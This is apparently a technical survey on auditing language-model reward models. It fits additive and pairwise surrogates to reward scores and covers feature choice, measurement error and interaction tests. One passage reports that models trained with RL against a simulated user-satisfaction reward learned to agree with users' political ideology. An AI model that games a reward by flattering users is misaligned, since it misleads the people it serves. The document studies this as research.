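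On aircraft wing noise data, simple averaging over a grid scored 0.986 and the full method scored 0.909. This test favoured averaging because Kim and colleagues used the same conditional averages to define the correct interactions. In the earlier example of $r = t + l$, these averages produce a false interaction when thoroughness and length are correlated, while a joint regression finds none because the two main effects already fit the score perfectly. The proof that ORACLE's target terms are orthogonal also holds only for independent features. For text, the joint regression is the safer choice despite its lower score here.

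The ranking score also depends on the number of bins. On the wing data, it was 0.907 with three bins per feature, 0.980 with five, 0.875 with seven and 0.853 with nine. Finer grids leave too few examples in each cell. Finding where an interaction is strongest was harder than ranking the pairs. The overlap with the correct tenth of cells was 0.30 with three bins and 0.09 with nine. Kim and colleagues also tried the method on the internal representations of image and text models, where it was less competitive because those features don't separate into distinct factors.

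*SAILS* (Heiß, Herbinger et al., 2026) starts from the same small changes in output as the accumulated local effects method. It fits an additive model to these changes, using all the other features, instead of averaging them within each interval of a feature. For example, if $r = t^2 + l + 0.5\,tl$, the slope with respect to thoroughness is $2t + 0.5\,l$. Among answers with the same thoroughness, only the interaction term's contribution, $0.5\,l$, varies. The method can also detect when an interaction is a simple product, so a single curve can replace the heatmap.

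ORACLE's regression needs only the scores and features of existing responses, so it is easy to apply to a reward model. SAILS needs predictions for altered inputs, but nobody can change a text's thoroughness slightly while keeping every other feature fixed. An auditor could apply SAILS to a flexible surrogate, but the results would then describe the surrogate rather than the reward model.

Heiß and colleagues assume that the model has no interactions among three or more features, and recommend detecting violations by checking how well the additive models fit. Some 2026 research on multi-agent reinforcement learning likewise assumes a second-order form for value functions, which estimate future rewards. Because that research assumes the form, it provides no evidence that a reward model's scores follow it.

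## Which features of a text can the effects be written in?

Every method for estimating main effects and interactions starts from a table with one row per response and one column per feature. For a criminal-justice risk score, most of that table already exists, because the score takes features such as age and prior arrests as inputs. A reward model takes tokens as input, so someone has to decide which properties of the text to measure, and every effect depends on that choice.

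The choice of features can determine whether there is an interaction. Suppose a score equals the share of an answer's lines that are list items. An auditor can reproduce this score exactly in two ways. If the auditor measures the share itself, the score is a single linear main effect. If the auditor counts list lines and total lines instead, the score is the ratio of the two counts. Turning four lines into list items then adds 0.5 points to an eight-line answer but 0.25 to a sixteen-line one, so the counts interact.

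### Counted surface properties

The simplest features are those a short program can count. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of votes in a French chatbot arena, counts a header wherever a line begins with one to six hash signs and a space, and bold text wherever double asterisks enclose other characters. It finds lists, code blocks and emoji with similar patterns. Anyone can repeat these counts, but the features can overlap in ways their names don't suggest. The type-token ratio, for example, is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. It measures lexical diversity but tends to fall as answers get longer, so the study also computes it within a moving window of 50 tokens.

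Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, measured how much counted formatting is worth to a small reward model. They treated headers and bold text as one feature and list markers as another. In 18,537 responses that had both, they deleted the markup and scored the text again:

| Deleted | Average loss in score (standard deviations) |
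|---|---|
| Headers and bold text | 0.174 |
| List markers | 0.028 |
| Both | 0.485 |

Removing the list markers lowers the reward by 0.028 when headers and bold text are present, and by 0.311 when they have been removed. The double difference is −0.283, so each kind of formatting adds less to the reward when the other is present.

Part of this interaction may come from how the features were defined. When the researchers deleted all the formatting, they also joined the lines of each list into one paragraph, which they didn't do in either single deletion. Line breaks are a third feature, and removing them could have caused some of the extra loss.

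### Ratings and concept scores

Counts can't measure correctness or clarity, so auditors often ask a language model to rate responses on such qualities, as in the additive model of ten judges. A concept-bottleneck reward model builds such ratings into the network, which predicts a score for each named concept and then computes the reward from those scores.

*Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* trained such a model on UltraFeedback, a data set of about 64,000 prompts with four responses each. A judge based on GPT-4o compared pairs of responses on ten concepts, including helpfulness, correctness, verbosity and readability. One small network learned to predict a score $c_k$ for each concept, and another learned to turn the prompt into a weight $w_k$ for each concept:

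$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{10} w_k(x)\, c_k(x,y)$$

For any single prompt, this is a weighted sum in which no two concepts interact. But the weights depend on the prompt, so every concept can interact with the prompt. For example, correctness might count for more for a coding question than for a poem request.

The researchers generated the preference labels as a linear combination of the ten concept ratings, so the experiment can't show whether human preferences have this form. It mainly tested which concept labels are worth collecting. Choosing the labels with the highest expected information gain improved the accuracy of the concept scores faster than choosing at random, while accuracy on preferences stayed about the same. Two models can therefore predict preferences equally well even if one has less accurate concept scores.

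A concept score can also carry information that its name doesn't cover, a problem known as concept leakage. The network learns to predict concepts and preferences together, so its "readability" score may partly reflect correctness if that helps predict preferences. Broad concepts cause a related problem in a surrogate. A helpfulness rating may reproduce a reward model's scores well because helpfulness is close to what the reward model was trained to predict, but an auditor learns little from this about which properties of the text matter.

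### Features discovered from data

A list drawn up in advance leaves out whatever nobody thought of. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, let an algorithm find the features in preference data:

1. Convert both responses in a pair to embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and subtract one from the other.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder on these differences. This is a small network that approximates each difference with a few units from a larger set, here about 4 out of 32.
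3. Show a language model five pairs that strongly activate a unit, and ask it to describe what distinguishes the responses.
4. Have another language model apply the description to 300 other pairs, and discard the unit if the answers don't correlate significantly with its activity.
5. Estimate how each remaining unit affects the human choice when the difference in length is held constant.

They applied this to seven data sets. In votes from LMArena, a public site for comparing chatbots, Markdown formatting raised a response's win rate by 19 percentage points and refusing the request lowered it by 31. Across the data sets, the features predicted choices with an average ROC-AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the same kind of data, so they achieved about two thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing. The researchers had removed questions with objectively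 correct answers, partly because embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness, so this method would probably miss a reward for accuracy.

An audit of a reward model would use the model's scores instead of human choices in step 5. The features would also need adapting, because they describe pairs of responses. The pairwise form requires a feature's value for a pair to be the difference between its values for the two responses. The autoencoder's units generally don't meet this requirement, because the autoencoder sets weak activations to zero. An auditor could keep the feature descriptions and have a judge rate each response on them.

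The Markdown unit in LMArena combines headings, lists and bold text. If lists counted for less alongside headings, as in the deletion experiment, a model using this unit could represent that only as a nonlinearity in the unit's main effect.

In *Dataset Featurization*, Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues (2025) had a language model compare each text with five others and propose yes-or-no features in words. They removed near-duplicates and features found in fewer than 5% of texts, then built a set by repeatedly adding the feature that most helped a second language model predict the original texts. GPT-4 rated responses on the selected features from 1 to 10, and the researchers fitted a linear preference model to the ratings. With 50 features, the model's accuracy was 68.1% on HH-RLHF, a data set of ranked chatbot responses, and 67.9% on SHP, which contains responses written by people on Reddit.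 With 14 features written by experts, accuracy was 68.9% and 65.9%, respectively.

The selection never used the preference labels, which avoids choosing features to fit noise in them. But it favours properties that carry a lot of information about the text over those that strongly affect the score. A rare phrase that greatly raises the score could fall below the 5% threshold.

### Sparse-autoencoder units

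Features can also come from inside the reward model. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a model called SARM around this idea. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the internal states of a Llama 3 model at its middle layer, removed the later layers, and computed the reward directly from the autoencoder's units:

$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W(h-b)\big), \qquad r = \sum_i w_i z_i$$

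Here $h$ is the internal state at the last token, and TopK keeps the largest activations and sets the others to zero. The version built from the 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 65,536 units, of which at most 192 are active for any response. GPT-4o described the units based on texts that activated them. A unit described as calculations and programming had a positive weight, and one described as harmful actions and advice had a negative weight.

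This didn't make the reward model less accurate. The larger version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, against 71.8 for a conventional reward model from the Skywork series. Replacing the trained autoencoder with random starting weights lowered the score to 68.4. Changing the weight of a safety-related unit raised scores for safe answers to safety prompts and hardly changed scores elsewhere.

SARM's reward is linear in its units, so it has no explicit interactions between them. But an ordinary reward model is also linear in its last internal state. In both models, the network has already combined the properties of the text before the linear step.

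The choice of features can hide the interaction in the earlier reward table for length and bullets, $r = L + B + 2LB$ in 0/1 coding. SARM could represent this reward with one unit for length, one for bullets, and a third that is active only for long bulleted answers, with weights 1, 1 and 2. An auditor would find only three main effects in the units, although the same score has a double difference of 2 in length and bullets. Training can produce such units because the autoencoder's weights stay fixed while the layers below it keep learning.

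TopK can add interactions of its own because a strongly activated unit can displace a weaker one. Suppose only one unit can be active, a list activates one unit at strength 2, a summary activates another at strength 3, and both units have a weight of 1. A response with only a list scores 2, and a response with a summary scores 3 whether or not it also has a list, because the summary unit displaces the list unit. The double difference is therefore 3 − 2 − 3 + 0 = −2. With 192 active units, the displacement is weaker but works the same way.

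### Do the labels match the measurements?

An effect is informative only to the extent that its feature's name accurately describes what the feature responds to. For example, SARM's "ethical considerations" unit also responds to a standard closing line that invites further questions, so its positive weight could partly reward polite endings.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, tested a set of labels against people's perceptions. They used PRISM, a public data set in which 1,396 participants rated 29,347 responses from 21 language models, and computed twelve features from the text. Seven were meant to match qualities from a survey. For "factual and informative", for example, they counted numbers and capitalised words per 100 words. The other five, including length, had no counterpart in the survey.

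Participants also rated how factual and informative their chosen response was. Of the twelve features, length had the strongest association with that rating, at 0.09 standard deviations per standard deviation of length. The feature designed to measure factuality had an association of only 0.01. Using the chosen response's own features instead of its differences from the alternatives raised the association with length to 0.16. Length was also the strongest predictor of overall ratings, with one standard deviation adding 5.56 points on a 100-point scale.

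These results show that two measurements labelled "factuality" can have little in common. They don't show that participants mistook length for accuracy, because longer answers can contain more information, the survey question combined "factual" with "informative", and the study didn't check whether the answers were true. If a judge's factuality rating also rises with length, part of the reward for length may appear in a surrogate as a reward for factuality. An auditor should therefore check how well simple counts predict each rating before naming an effect after it.

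Labels can even depend on which language model helped define them. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) represented a concept as a direction in a reward model's internal state. They computed the direction as the average difference between texts written to show a lot of the concept and texts written to show little, and had two language models write the texts from identical prompts. The two models' directions for creativity had a cosine similarity of 0.95, where 1 means identical. For repetition it was −0.25, so a reward for repetition by one definition could look like a penalty by the other. Both sets of texts looked correct on inspection, and directions from two halves of the same model's texts agreed closely, so noise doesn't explain the difference.

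### Measurement error and correlated features

Even a well-named feature may be measured with error. Take the earlier score $r = t$, which depends on thoroughness alone, with a correlation of 0.5 between thoroughness and length $l$. The auditor measures length exactly but has only a judge's rating $m = t + e$, where $e$ is random error. The rating's reliability is the share of its variance that comes from true thoroughness. With unlimited data, the best surrogate has these slopes:

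| Reliability of the rating | Slope for rated thoroughness | Slope for length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.29 |

Error in the thoroughness rating weakens the estimated effect of thoroughness and creates a false effect of length, because length helps to predict the thoroughness that the rating missed. Noise shrinks the estimated effect of the noisy feature towards zero, but not necessarily the effects of features correlated with it.

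If the true effect is curved, the same error creates a false interaction. Let the score be $r = t^2$, which still ignores length. With a reliability of 0.5, the expected score is

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid m, l] = 0.43 + (0.43\,m + 0.29\,l)^2$$

The square contains the product term $0.24\,ml$, so even a perfectly fitted surrogate will show an interaction between thoroughness and length. Purification can't remove it, and more responses would only make it look more certain, but better ratings would help. If two judges make independent errors of equal size, the correlation between their ratings equals the reliability, so we can estimate the reliability by having both judges rate a sample. Judges that share a bias towards long answers would look more reliable than they are.

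Counts and text-matching rules make errors too. Chen and colleagues wrote rules to find feedback in which participants asked for shorter responses. An independent coder confirmed 77% of the cases the rules flagged, but the rules found only an estimated 22% of all such requests.

Strong correlation between features makes their effects harder to estimate separately, even without measurement error. If $t$ and $l$ have a correlation of 0.95, the curve $t^2$ and the product $tl$ have a correlation of 0.97. If a surrogate's curve for thoroughness is slightly too stiff, an interaction term can therefore compensate. The standard error of each linear effect is also 3.2 times as large as it would be with uncorrelated features.

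A long list of named concepts can therefore contain much less information than it seems to. Eldagla and colleagues estimated that their library of eleven concepts had an effective rank of 3.48, meaning it varied in only about three or four independent directions. The directions for safety and values had a cosine similarity of 0.98, so an auditor might do better to merge them.

Comparing similar responses can help separate correlated features. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) calculated new weights for 74,508 training pairs to make a reward model less dependent on style. The weights tended to be lower when the preferred response had more bullets, with a correlation of −0.073. Among the 17,029 pairs whose responses differed by fewer than 30 words, the correlation was +0.005, so the apparent adjustment for bullets was mostly an adjustment for length. However, *What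 Wins a Vote?* points out that length may also reflect completeness, so holding it constant can remove part of a real difference in quality.

### Planting a known effect

One way to test whether an audit can handle these problems is to run it on data with a known answer. Eldagla and colleagues did this for their method, which splits a reward learned from many users into a shared part and a part specific to each user. They created 60 artificial users, each with positive and negative weights on some of ten concepts. All the users judged the same pool of 1,200 responses, and their weights determined their choices in 14,400 pairs.

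The test used prompts held out from fitting, since the method could otherwise have memorised which response won. On one split, a single direction for all users predicted 52% of choices, each user's own fitted direction predicted 91%, and the planted direction predicted 100%. But in a separate identification test, the method matched only about half of the users to the right planted direction.

The researchers also planted preferences in the embeddings of real PRISM responses. Accuracy rose from 54% without the planted signal to about 83% with it. On the original PRISM preferences, the user-specific part brought no reliable improvement, although the planted test shows that the method could have detected a signal of that strength with the same amount of data.

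These planted rewards were weighted sums of concepts, so they tested only main effects. To test for interactions, an auditor could keep real responses and their measured features, replace the reward with a formula whose pure terms are known, and run the whole audit. One formula should contain an interaction of realistic size, and another should contain curved main effects but no interaction, to show how often the audit reports a false interaction. To include measurement error, the auditor could compute the planted reward from one judge's ratings and give the surrogate ratings from another judge.

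Planting an effect in an actual reward model is a harder test, because the network may not learn exactly what the auditor intended. Wang, Zhang and colleagues, who ran the deletion experiment, retrained their reward model on pairs made up of a response and a copy with one feature deleted. They shifted the preference labels to make that feature more or less valuable, and trained a placebo model on the same pairs with unshifted labels. A planted effect passed if it had the right sign and was at least three times as large as the typical unintended change in other features. On responses from trained policies, 15 of 16 planted effects passed. The intended change for headers and bold text was about 1.9 standard deviations, but the measured changes were between 0.45 and 0.87, so an auditor should compare a surrogate with the measured effect rather than the intended one. An auditor could plant an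 interaction the same way, by shifting the labels for headers only in responses that also contain lists.

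## How much of a reward model do low-order terms capture?

Nobody appears to have measured how closely main effects and pairwise interactions can reproduce a language reward model's score. The nearest evidence comes from models that combine judges' ratings, score school essays or assess criminal risk. Where researchers compared main effects alone with main effects plus interactions, the interactions usually added little, and the measured features sometimes missed much more of the score than the interactions added.

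### Splitting the variance by successive fits

The split needs three surrogates that use the same scores and the same features. The first has only main effects, the second adds pairwise interactions, and the third can combine the features in any way, as a neural network or a large ensemble of trees can. If their fidelities are $R_1^2$, $R_2^2$ and $R_\ast^2$, the variance of the score divides into four parts:

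$$1 = \underbrace{R_1^2}_{\text{main effects}} + \underbrace{(R_2^2 - R_1^2)}_{\text{added by pairs}} + \underbrace{(R_\ast^2 - R_2^2)}_{\text{added by larger groups}} + \underbrace{(1 - R_\ast^2)}_{\text{outside the features}}$$

Each surrogate can represent everything the previous one can, so with enough data no part is negative. Unlike Sobol indices, the parts also add up when features are correlated. This is because, in the least-squares formulation that Lengerich and colleagues use, the error of the best additive fit is uncorrelated with every additive function of the features, so the pairwise surrogate can improve on that fit only by explaining variance that main effects can't.

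Suppose the three fits give these results (the numbers are invented):

| Surrogate | $R^2$ | Added |
|---|---|---|
| Main effects | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Main effects and pairs | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| Any function of the same features | 0.55 | 0.01 |
| Outside the features | – | 0.45 |

The pairwise surrogate explains 54% of the variance in reward, which is 98% of the variance the features can explain (55%). Curves and heatmaps can therefore describe almost everything these features do, but nearly half of the variance depends on something other than these features. If scores are roughly Gaussian and the auditor measures fidelity within prompts, a surrogate with a fidelity of 0.54 picks the same winner as the reward model in about 76% of comparisons, compared with 75% for main effects alone.

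Main effects are fitted before pairs, so they get credit for all the variance they can reproduce, including variance that comes from interactions. The earlier score $r = tl$, for example, is the product of thoroughness and length. When these features have a correlation of 0.5, the best curves for the two together reproduce 64.0% of the variance. Adding politeness, which has the same correlation with both features but no influence on the score, raises the figure to 64.4% and leaves less for pairs. A small share for pairs therefore means that main effects can reproduce the interactions on ordinary responses. The double differences may still be large. In the earlier table, the interaction between length and bullets fell to 1.2% of the variance while its double difference stayed at 2.

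The third fit, the flexible surrogate, is the hardest to get right because no search covers every function of the features. If it fits badly, $R_\ast^2$ is too low and the 98% figure is too high. In the Wells Fargo simulations, XGBoost often did worse than the pairwise models even though it could represent any function they could.

An auditor can check $R_\ast^2$ without any surrogate by finding pairs of responses with identical feature values and comparing their scores:

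$$1 - R_\ast^2 = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(r_1 - r_2)^2 \mid z_1 = z_2\big]}{2\operatorname{Var}(r)}$$

If the scores have a variance of 1 and pairs of responses with identical feature values have a mean squared score difference of 0.9, the features leave half of that, or 45% of the variance, unexplained. Exact matches are common with a few yes/no features but rare with a long list. Using near matches overstates the unexplained share, because some of the score difference then comes from differences in the features.

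### When the additive share is not a ceiling

An auditor who already has curves from an explanation tool may want to use them instead of fitting an additive surrogate. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) tested how well the sum of such curves reproduces a model's predictions. Their main case is partial dependence, which corresponds to the marginal version of a main effect.

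If the features are independent, the sum of the partial dependence curves is provably the best additive approximation to the model, so neither rescaling the curves nor using curves from another method can improve it. Any remaining error comes from interactions. The sum's fidelity, $R_1^2$, is therefore the highest that any additive description can reach.

Summing partial dependence curves fails to give the best additive surrogate when features are correlated, because partial dependence averages over combinations that rarely occur. For $r = tl$, the average of $vl$ over all lengths is zero at any fixed thoroughness $v$, so the curve for thoroughness is flat. The curve for length is flat for the same reason. Their sum has a fidelity of 0, while the best additive surrogate reaches 0.64. An auditor who took 0 as the maximum additive fidelity would attribute the entire score to the interaction.

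The problem is common in practice. Selbæk and Hammer tested accumulated local effects, SHAP (which uses Shapley values) and LIME (which fits a simple model around each case) on 13 real data sets and four kinds of model. These methods' summed curves exceeded the supposed ceiling in 48% of the combinations of data set, model and method. SHAP's curves had an average fidelity of 0.80, against 0.70 for partial dependence. On artificial data with independent features, SHAP was slightly worse than partial dependence, as the theorem requires. Selbæk and Hammer excluded a data set where partial dependence failed very badly for one model, so its average on the remaining data probably overstates its fidelity.

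As a quick test for harmful correlation, they suggest giving each curve its own coefficient and refitting by least squares. With independent features, refitting changed fidelity by no more than 0.4% for three of the four kinds of model. At a correlation of 0.85, it raised fidelity from 0.54 to 0.81 for neural networks, but only from 0.91 to 0.94 for random forests. Their untested explanation is that neural networks extrapolate more freely to feature combinations absent from the data. Reward models are neural networks, so summed partial dependence curves may be especially unreliable for them.

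Two-feature curves would raise the maximum achievable fidelity, and Selbæk and Hammer note that their theorem extends to such curves. But most of the possible pairs contribute almost nothing, and choosing which to keep requires the fitting that their method avoids. An auditor with correlated features should fit the additive and pairwise surrogates directly. Selbæk and Hammer's shuffling control is still worth using, because a fidelity measure that stayed high after the values along each curve were shuffled would not depend on the curves. When they shuffled the values along each partial dependence curve, fidelity fell from 0.70 to −0.65, which is worse than predicting the average every time.

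### Ten judges and 14 personas

The multi-judge study by Sprejer and colleagues comes closest to comparing an additive surrogate with a flexible one on ratings of text. Its surrogates used ten judges' ratings to predict the scores of a language model playing 14 personas. The target for each of 2,000 UltraFeedback examples was the score from one persona drawn at random. In a second version, the target was the average score of all the personas.

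| Surrogate | $R^2$, one random persona | $R^2$, average of 14 personas |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating on a fixed scale | 0.498 | – |
| Linear regression | 0.544 | – |
| Additive model with curves | 0.575 | 0.695 |
| Neural network | 0.578 | 0.690 |

As Sprejer and colleagues describe it, the linear regression fitted a straight line to the average of the ratings. The increase from 0.544 to 0.575 therefore comes from both fitting curves and weighting each judge separately. The network could also use any interaction between judges, but this added only 0.003.

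That gap is too small to distinguish from zero. The test set had 400 examples, which gives each $R^2$ a standard error of about 0.03, and comparing both models on the same examples cancels only part of that error. With the average persona as the target, the additive model had the higher $R^2$. That could not happen with unlimited data and perfect fitting, so the network's fit must have been imperfect. Either interactions between these ratings are weak, or 1,600 training examples were too few for the network to learn them.

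Some of the unexplained variance in the first column comes from disagreement between personas, because no surrogate can predict from the ratings which persona the researchers drew. Dividing 0.575 by 0.695 gives 0.83, which implies that this disagreement made up about 17% of the variance in that column. A reward model gives the same response the same score every time, so an audit would not have this noise. Even without it, in the second column, the ratings left about 30% of the variance unexplained.

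The result doesn't show how much low-order terms would capture of a reward model that reads text. The personas are simulated, and language models produced both their scores and the ratings, so the relationship between the two may be simpler than the one between a reward model and its features. The judges had also done much of the combining of text properties when they assigned the ratings. The rubric for truthfulness runs from 0 to 4 and caps the rating at 0.9 if a single core claim is false, even if everything else is accurate. The cap is an interaction between properties of the text, but one curve can represent it because it falls within a single rating. A surrogate that counted true and false claims separately would need a pairwise term.

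How much a feature contributes also depends on the distribution of responses. Harmlessness contributed very little to the additive model. Sprejer and colleagues call this concerning for safety, but it may only mean that few of the answers were harmful. A feature that hardly varies can't account for much of the variance in scores, even if the score would drop sharply for a harmful answer.

### Surrogates of models that read text

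Hemenway and Wolfe (2026), in *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models*, fitted surrogates to models that read text. They trained six versions of DeBERTa, a small language model, to score school essays, one for each combination of three assignments and two traits, which they called expression and conventions. They measured 61 features, from sentence length to the share of academic words, in about 12,700 essays per assignment, and fitted random forests to predict the models' scores from these features. On held-out essays, the forests explained between 81% and 95% of the variance in those scores.

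These figures are estimates of $R_\ast^2$, so 5% to 19% of the variance lay outside the features or beyond what the forests could learn. They don't measure how much of the fidelity required interactions. The three simpler approaches, such as factor analysis, had lower fidelity, but none was an additive model with a curve for each feature. Some of the 61 features also combine others, which could hide an interaction inside a single feature. For example, "evidence strength" draws on both references to the source text and the completeness of the essay.

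A language reward model will probably be harder to reproduce than the essay models. Each essay model scored a single assignment, so its surrogate never had to learn how effects change with the prompt. School essays also differ widely in fluency, which counts can measure fairly well, whereas reward models often must rank fluent answers that differ in accuracy.

High fidelity also didn't guarantee that the features matched what the models were supposed to assess. Features that corresponded to the scoring rubric accounted for 90% to 95% of the importance for expression, but only 12% to 18% for conventions, which covers grammar and punctuation. The grammar features were crude, and one checked only a few patterns of subject-verb agreement. The forests presumably reproduced the conventions scores through other features that tend to accompany good grammar. Of the 20 most important features, 75%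 to 90% were the same for both traits. A surrogate like this could fail on an essay with sophisticated vocabulary and poor punctuation, despite its high fidelity on ordinary essays.

The share of the reward that features explain can also depend on the task. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained language models in three simulated settings, using a Llama model's prediction of how satisfied a user would be with each response as the reward. They then regressed this reward on a rating of harmful behaviour and on language features, such as warnings and questions to the user. For political questions, the harm rating measured agreement with the user's ideology and explained most of the reward. In the therapy setting, the harm rating and language features together explained little of it. Questions to the user raised the reward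 in the therapy setting and in one where users asked for advice.

The regression included no interaction terms, although the study's design makes an interaction likely. Half of the simulated users were easy to please with encouragement, and the other half were open to caution. Encouraging a risky plan should therefore raise the reward more for the first half. A main-effects regression on both halves would average the two effects and could give an estimate near zero.

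### Do weak features matter through their interactions?

Oprea and Bâra argue that features with weak effects of their own influence preferences through their interactions. As explained earlier, their main result, a rise in ROC-AUC from 0.74 to 0.84 after adding four features to a text-based reward model, could occur without any interaction. They trained the model on 160,800 pairs from HH-RLHF and tested it on 8,550. Its score has the form

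$$r = w^\top h + \phi^\top f + \psi^\top (h \odot f)$$

where $h$ is the encoder's representation of the prompt and response, and $f$ contains length, toxicity, a refusal indicator and similarity to the prompt. The last term lets a feature's weight depend on the text.

The study doesn't isolate any interaction. The formula doesn't multiply any two of the four features together, and the researchers never removed the last term to measure its contribution. Toxicity alone raised the ROC-AUC by 0.06, more than half of the joint gain, so its effect is hard to call weak.

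The evidence for weak effects comes mostly from comparing all chosen responses with all rejected ones. Chosen responses averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, about 72–73% of each group counted as refusals, and toxicity was close to zero in both. Such comparisons can hide a strong main effect, because annotators choose between responses to the same prompt. Suppose the chosen and rejected responses have toxicity scores of 0.01 and 0.02 for one prompt, 0.10 and 0.11 for another, and 0.50 and 0.51 for a third. The less toxic response wins every time, but the group averages are almost the same, at 0.20 and 0.21.

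An interaction is still plausible for refusals. Refusing should help when a request is harmful and hurt when it is harmless, and these effects could cancel in the overall rates. Adding only the refusal indicator raised the ROC-AUC by 0.02, but a consistent preference within pairs could also explain the increase. Training the model with and without the last term, on the same pairs and features, would show whether letting the weights depend on the text improves its predictions. Testing for interactions between the features would require product terms such as length times toxicity.

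### Finding out what the features miss

*Distill-and-Compare*, in which Tan and colleagues audited risk scores, is the main precedent for this kind of surrogate audit. It includes two cases with known answers. The first was a simple published formula for the risk that a person stopped by the police has a weapon, which adds 3 points for one circumstance and 1 point for each of two others. The surrogate recovered these numbers and gave every other feature a weight of zero. The second was a Chicago Police score for involvement in shootings. The police said the score used eight of the 16 features in the data, and the surrogate gave importance only to those eight.

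Tan and colleagues also fitted surrogates of increasing flexibility. The table shows their typical error (the root mean squared error) for three scores, including Lending Club's ratings of loans:

| Score and range | Linear | Main effects | With pairs | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, 1–10 | 2.11 | 2.01 | 2.00 | 2.02 |
| Lending Club, 2–36 | 3.27 | 2.60 | 2.52 | 2.48 |
| Chicago Police, 0–500 | 17.4 | 17.2 | 16.5 | 14.0 |

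The three rows need different remedies. For Lending Club, adding single-feature curves closed most of the gap between the linear model and the forest, and adding pairwise terms closed much of the rest. For the Chicago score, the forest's squared error was 28% lower than the pairwise surrogate's, so interactions among three or more features probably matter. For COMPAS, every surrogate, however flexible, had an error of about two points on a ten-point scale, which suggests that the score used features absent from the data.

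To test for missing features, the researchers used their second transparent model, which predicts real outcomes such as reoffending from the same features. If the score depends on a missing feature that also predicts the outcome, both models should make larger errors on the same people. For COMPAS, the correlation between the errors had a 95% confidence interval of 0.10 to 0.13. For the other scores, the interval included zero or came very close to it. Too little data was a less likely explanation for the error on COMPAS, because training on 1,000 people raised it to only 2.1.

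An auditor could apply the test to a reward model by fitting a second surrogate to human preferences and measuring the correlation between the two surrogates' errors on the same pairs. The correlation would almost certainly be positive, since no list of features covers everything that affects both people and reward models. The test would be more useful for comparing lists of features. If adding a rating of correctness lowered the correlation, correctness would account for part of what the original list had missed.

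The test would also miss a reward for something people don't care about, such as a stock phrase, because that would affect only the errors in predicting the reward. It can give a false positive when both surrogates leave out the same three-way interaction, since their errors will then be correlated even if no feature is missing.

### No direct attempt so far

No study published by early December 2026 appears to have fitted purified pairwise terms to the scores of a language reward model. Researchers have used parts of this method separately. *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (2026) applies functional ANOVA to language models' internal states, with terms for each of three inputs, each pair and all three together. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) uses explainable boosting machines with pairwise terms to imitate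 a control policy. It proposes training the most accurate version first, then pruning or extending it with expert advice, even if that reduces accuracy.

Outside language, researchers have learned readable rewards directly from preferences. Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, represent the reward as a decision tree with a fixed value at each leaf. The tree is readable, and it can represent interactions among more than two features because a path can split on a different feature at each step.

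Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023), in *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour*, applied such trees to three simulated flying tasks with 30 features and found them competitive with neural reward models. The tasks were easier than scoring text because the artificial judge's preferences depended only on features among those 30. All three target rewards were also sums of single-feature terms, such as a penalty for distance from another aircraft plus a penalty for flying too low. A main-effects model could have represented them exactly, so the experiment gives no information about interactions.

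Existing methods are enough to test this directly on a language reward model. An auditor could score several responses to each of many prompts, fit the three surrogates to score differences within prompts, and report all four parts of the variance alongside the purified terms. Repeating the fits with a second list of features would be worthwhile, because the same score can appear as a main effect or an interaction depending on whether a feature is a count or a ratio. The variance shares would apply only to responses like those in the sample, and a policy trained against the reward may write different ones.

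## How can an interaction in a reward model be tested?

When a surrogate shows an interaction between length and bullets, an auditor might claim that the same pattern would appear in the scores of a new sample of responses. Statistical tests on the surrogate can support this claim, but not the stronger claim that the reward model responds to the combination when somebody changes the text. The pattern might instead come from a reward for thoroughness, so testing the stronger claim requires an experiment with rewritten answers.

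### Testing a surrogate for additive structure

Noise alone gives almost every fitted interaction a value other than zero, so the auditor has to know how large a value chance could produce. Mentch and Hooker (2016), in *Formal Hypothesis Tests for Additive Structure in Random Forests*, developed a test for this. It starts with a grid of $N_1$ values of one feature and $N_2$ values of the other. An ensemble of decision trees predicts the score at each grid point, and the auditor removes what row and column averages can explain:

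$$d_{ij} = \hat F_{ij} - \hat F_{i\cdot} - \hat F_{\cdot j} + \hat F_{\cdot\cdot}$$

Here $\hat F_{ij}$ is the prediction at a grid point, and the other three terms are the averages of its row, its column and the whole grid. The null hypothesis is that the score is a sum $F_1(x_1) + F_2(x_2)$ at every grid point, in which case every $d_{ij}$ is zero apart from sampling error. The test statistic combines them all:

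$$T = d^\top \hat\Sigma_d^{-1} d$$

where $\hat\Sigma_d$ is the estimated covariance matrix of the $d_{ij}$ (the inverse is a generalised one, because they sum to zero in each row and column). If the null hypothesis is true, $T$ approximately follows a chi-square distribution with $(N_1-1)(N_2-1)$ degrees of freedom. A 4 × 4 grid gives nine, and the 5% threshold is then 16.92. In data on wood thrush populations, Mentch and Hooker got 52.30 for pollution against elevation and bird abundance, so those two groups of features interact.

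The test needs to know how much the predictions would vary from sample to sample, and ordinary random forests give no simple formula for this. Mentch and Hooker therefore fit each tree to a small random subsample. The average of many such trees is approximately normal, with variance

$$\frac{k^2}{n}\,\zeta_1 + \frac{1}{m}\,\zeta_k$$

where $n$ is the number of examples, $k$ the subsample size and $m$ the number of trees. $\zeta_1$ measures how much a single training example shifts a tree's expected prediction, and $\zeta_k$ is the variance of a single tree's prediction. More trees shrink only the second term. The theory treats examples as independent, so an auditor with several responses per prompt should draw whole prompts into each subsample.

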